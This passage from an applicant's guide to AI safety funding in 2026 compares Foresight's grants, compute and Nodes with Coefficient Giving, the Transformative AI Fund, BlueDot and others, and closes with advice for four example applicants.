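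Foresight has not published how many GPUs it has. It was still building the San Francisco system when it published *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, which announced a launch party. In *Systems Administrator & Compute Support*, a job listing that closed in March 2026, it sought a contractor to maintain shared GPU servers for 2–10 hours a week. Those hours suggest a few servers rather than a large cluster, but this is a guess.

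Even one server with eight H100s could be useful. Shared equally among ten projects, it would give each about 3,500 GPU-hours over six months, nearly as many as the $12,000 buys. A small Node would make experiments cheaper and keep sensitive data off a cloud company's computers, but it would not change which experiments are possible, since the same server would need seven years to train the 8-billion-parameter model. Until Foresight publishes its computing capacity, applicants should budget for rented GPUs and ask how much of that cost a Node could cover.

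### What the workspace adds

Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node, writes in *A Node Manager's Diary April and May* that both Nodes opened on 1 April 2026. Once a week, the Berlin Node's members work there together, have lunch and then present their work. In its first two months, the Node also hosted talks, a roundtable on programming with AI agents, and a 12-hour member-organised workshop on building agents for research. At one lunch, two visitors began discussing whether the Node could host their brain-scanning equipment for a workshop in July.

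The argument for all this is that people who share a room notice what others are stuck on. Royes, the manager, calls this an "operating intuition" in *Today is a big day for Foresight*, and it is plausible. The diary is good evidence that people use the space, but two months of events cannot show whether the research improved, and Royes has an interest in the Node doing well.

Grantees use the workspace for free, and Foresight pays for travel to some events. Foresight does not mention housing in its terms. Two months' rent in San Francisco at $3,000 a month would be an eighth of the researcher's salary in the worked budget.

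## How it compares with Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and whom it suits

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a well-known source of small AI safety grants for individuals, closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the group of donor-supported funds it belonged to, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, still takes applications but mostly wants people who will start new organisations. Foresight has not had an open call for applications since 31 October.

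The table gives each funder's latest terms. Most come from the funders themselves, but the review times for Coefficient's smaller calls and for the Transformative AI Fund come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November.

| | Foresight | Coefficient Giving | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Local compute, coordination, AI-first science | Technical safety, security, policy, building the field | Technical safety and governance, some forecasting |
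| Usual grant | $30,000–100,000 | $200,000 and up for new organisations | Under $150,000 |
| Money for 2026 | About $3M, all subjects | Over $1B | About $0.9M to start with; raising more |
| How to apply | Online form, by a deadline | Short submission, then a proposal and pitch if invited | Online form, any time |
| Decision | About three months | No fixed time for founders; within three months for smaller calls | 6–8 weeks, longer at present |
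| Location | San Francisco or Berlin strongly preferred | Anywhere, but payment outside the US can take longer | No restriction stated |
| Overhead | At most 10% of direct costs | No cap stated for founders | No cap stated |
| Open-source output | Required | No requirement stated for founders | No requirement stated |
| Feedback | None if unsuccessful | Some applicants get no reply | Aims to reply reliably; feedback not promised |

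### What happened to the Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017 the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. The average was about $43,000, almost the same as in Foresight's first round. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund paid out $12.16 million. Neither figure is a guide to later years. In 2024 the LTFF was still giving $5–6 million a year, roughly four times Foresight's estimated spending on AI safety. In 2025, according to Manifund, it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million. For 2026 the public database shows $0.69 million, and EA Funds' chart $1.52 million.

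*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, gives the reasons for the closure. Other funders had set up large programs in the same subjects, and the managers thought they had better uses for their time. The fund also had friction with its host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, because grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics created legal risk for the charity. These were often the grants the manager most wanted to make. The Transformative AI Fund has the same host and may have the same problem, though the manager understands that the host is working on it.

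The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. About $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million was seed money for the new fund.

Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund full-time. EA Funds said the first months would be slow and declined to promise a response time until it could keep to one. By 1 November it had published none of the fund's grants. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* sensibly holds that donors can learn little about a fund with a different team from an evaluation of the LTFF. Applicants have equal reason not to assume that the Transformative AI Fund will favor the same kinds of work as the LTFF.

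### Coefficient Giving now looks for founders

In early 2025 an unknown researcher could approach Open Philanthropy quite easily. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which closed on 15 April 2025, asked for a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. In a separate call for governance work, it preferred grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects try other funders first, including the LTFF. The last deadline listed for that call was 25 January 2026.

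Nothing has directly replaced the technical call. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* lists open programs for events, training and similar work, but none for ordinary technical research. Coefficient Giving's closest program is *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9–18 months, $2–20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. A researcher who wants $80,000 for a set of experiments can send an unsolicited proposal, but Coefficient says it rarely funds those.

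Coefficient Giving commits far more money than Foresight. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient's AI safety work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 Coefficient was committing the equivalent of Foresight's annual budget about every six hours. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant would fund Foresight's whole program at its 2026 level for 53 years, and it is more than four times what the LTFF gave away in its lifetime.

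Coefficient can also be much faster, at least when it wants to fund someone. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to establish an institute. Foresight takes about three months to decide on far smaller grants. But people Coefficient has never heard of are unlikely to get a decision that quickly, and may not hear back at all.

### Are Foresight's subjects still neglected?

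The simplest test is whether another funder would now pay for the same project. The answer varies a lot by subject, and sometimes depends more on who is applying.

#### Security

This is the weakest case, because a small grant to verify one more library would now add little. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude has written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A grant to work out which properties are worth proving might still add a lot.

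The AI Safety Fund, which several AI companies and foundations set up in 2023, has also paid for security work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants totalling over $5 million, at least three on cybersecurity. Judging by the titles, those three mostly measure how AI changes attack and defence, whereas Foresight also funded people to build secure systems. The fund is spending its remaining money on narrow projects, so it isn't much of an alternative today.

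Other funders want more security work. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists AI information security as a subject with important gaps, and attributes them to a shortage of promising applications. If this is right, there is a greater shortage of people to do security work than of donors willing to pay for it.

#### Multipolar scenarios

Research on the risks from many interacting AI agents is now hard to call neglected. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, five funders, including Google DeepMind and ARIA, offered up to $10 million for it, three times what Foresight planned to give across all its subjects in 2026. Smaller projects could receive up to $300,000 and larger ones up to $1 million. Two of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants also went to work on groups of agents.

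Still, the joint call closed in August, and Manifund found no announced winners by 1 November. Companies could not lead a project, and independent researchers needed a nonprofit to hold the money. Foresight pays individuals and companies directly. An independent researcher seeking $40,000 for an idea about collusion may therefore have few other funders to approach, while a university team working on the same question has several.

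#### Automated research and forecasting

Coefficient Giving, the largest potential funder of forecasting, had planned to give $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of these projects than planned.

Charity has less to add in this apparent gap if AI companies produce good forecasters anyway, and the same call predicted that AI forecasters would soon match or beat the best human ones. Someone would still need to choose questions that matter to decision-makers and explain the answers to them. Foresight no longer has a separate forecasting heading, so it is not filling the gap either, but the Transformative AI Fund does include forecasting.

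Automated research is harder to assess. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate their own research, but less reason to build tools for outsiders who want to find faults in their models. A small grant could well fund such a tool when nobody else would.

#### Neurotechnology and brain emulation

Foresight's claim holds up best for brain emulation. None of the thirteen funders that Manifund profiles lists it as a subject. The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the emulation report discussed earlier. Public agencies fund brain mapping, but as neuroscience rather than to make AI safer.

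The nearest match is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 SFF added special rounds for subjects it had not usually supported, including one of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement and empowerment. That round closed on 8 July, and SFF had published no recommendations by 1 November. A project on brain-computer interfaces might have fitted it, but it is more doubtful that one on emulation would have.

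#### The newer subjects

The thirteen profiles do not mention home computing clusters or AI insurance either. Other funders may have considered these subjects and decided against them, rather than overlooked them. For example, Tallinn's priorities include certifying data centres and building controls into AI hardware. Someone who wants those things could reasonably think it harmful to sell AI clusters for people's homes.

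#### Small grants in any subject

Many funders support general alignment research, as Foresight says, but most applicants get nothing. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million program that received more than 800 applications for its first round, so under 8% succeeded. In another 2026 round, run by grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but there was only enough money for 33, at about $30,000 each.

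So small grants may be more neglected than most of the subjects Foresight funds, though they are becoming less so. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, worth $9.15 million in total.

### The money expected from AI companies

All of this could change quickly if employees and investors at Anthropic and OpenAI become rich. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that the two companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in new charitable wealth. Giving away 10% of that a year would come to $37 billion, or "$40-ish billion" in the words of Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. The money would go to every kind of cause, and Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how large its own share would be. *AI safety's funding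 wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would, awkwardly, come to depend on how highly investors value them.

Grantmakers disagree about what will be scarce if the money comes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that a shortage of grantmakers is holding up most of the capital. The manager who announced the LTFF's closure doubts that the main need is more time for evaluation, and would rather have people who notice good ideas that others have underrated. EA Funds thinks the field lacks organisations that can absorb the money.

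The disagreement matters for Foresight because its $3 million would pay for 30 to 100 grants of the usual size. If evaluators' time is the bottleneck, that many grants would take a lot of careful reading to distribute very little money. But if the bottleneck is noticing odd ideas early, a small funder with unusual tastes could be much more valuable than one would expect from its budget. The second view seems more plausible for emulation than for security, where large funders are already looking.

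### Four applicants

#### A security engineer in Berlin with a three-month prototype

Foresight suits this engineer in almost every way except timing. The project is small, concrete and easy to do at the Berlin Node. But no call is open, and a three-month review would take as long as building the prototype. The September call also had no security heading, so the engineer would have had to present the work as verification between agents or as protection for local clusters.

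The GTR AI Safety Fund is a better first try for money now. Its parent foundation is in Berlin, it covers cybersecurity, and it asks for a CV and one to three pages. It aims to give a first answer within 21 days. The fund opened only in September 2026 and has not published its grant sizes. BlueDot's Rapid Grants take five days on average and go up to $20,000, or two and a half months' pay at $8,000 a month. The engineer could separately ask Foresight for a desk, then apply for a larger grant at its next call with a working prototype.

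#### A neuroscientist whose lab charges high overhead

Foresight is the obvious funder for an emulation project, but its limit on overhead is an obvious problem for the university's finance office. Suppose the direct costs are $90,000 and the university normally adds 60% for overhead. It would expect $54,000, but Foresight would pay at most $9,000, so someone would have to cover or waive the other $45,000.

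The neuroscientist should settle this before writing the proposal. Schmidt Sciences, which ran the joint call on AI agents, has a similar 10% limit, so a university that has taken its money may already have a procedure for exceptions. Foresight may also agree to count costs that clearly belong to the project, such as microscope time, as direct costs. Patient data would be hard to reconcile with Foresight's open-source rule. The Transformative AI Fund is a poor substitute because it does not mention emulation, though it lists digital sentience as a minor interest.

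#### A remote newcomer to interpretability

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a mainstream part of safety research, so it falls outside Foresight's current subjects. A newcomer who works remotely would also be weak on two more of Foresight's criteria. Reworking a proposal to fit would not be a good use of this person's time.

BlueDot is the place to apply first. A Rapid Grant could pay for a first project. Someone ready to leave a job could apply for a Career Transition Grant. These grants generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000, and decisions take 12 days on average. Coefficient's application page still listed its own career funding in mid-November, but Manifund reports that the program moved to BlueDot on 4 September. The Transformative AI Fund is a good second place to apply, especially for a research project that doesn't involve changing careers.

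#### A team that needs $1 million

A $1 million grant would be a third of Foresight's 2026 budget, and EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare. Project Tailwind is a better fit for the team, because $1 million falls well within its smallest category.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggest that the case would be strong if the project directly tackles catastrophic AI risk and its founders are ready to spend years on it. The team does not need a legal entity yet, and it can budget for competitive salaries. It may also propose a new group inside an existing organisation. A university lab that wants $1 million to continue its present research is a much weaker fit, and may do better to wait for another joint call like the one on AI agents.

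Because Coefficient does not promise to answer, the team should also apply through Lightcone Commons. Manifund reports that its first round was likely to give out about $45 million, two to three times the original estimate.

### Applying to several funders

*We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants filling in five slightly different forms that ask the same questions. Some of this repetition is avoidable because Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, in addition to the proposals Foresight shares. It is too late to apply for the platform's second round, but Lightcone now aims to hold a round every month, so the wait may be much shorter than under the original quarterly timetable.

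Applicants can divide the budget into pieces that make sense alone, such as three months of salary or a fixed amount of compute, so that a partial grant is still useful and two funders do not pay for the same thing. They should tell each funder what they have asked the others for, and check that they can accept all the conditions together, including Foresight's open-source rule.

They should also write each application themselves. Coefficient automatically filters out Project Tailwind submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated, so a proposal that a chatbot has adapted for each funder may never reach a human reviewer.
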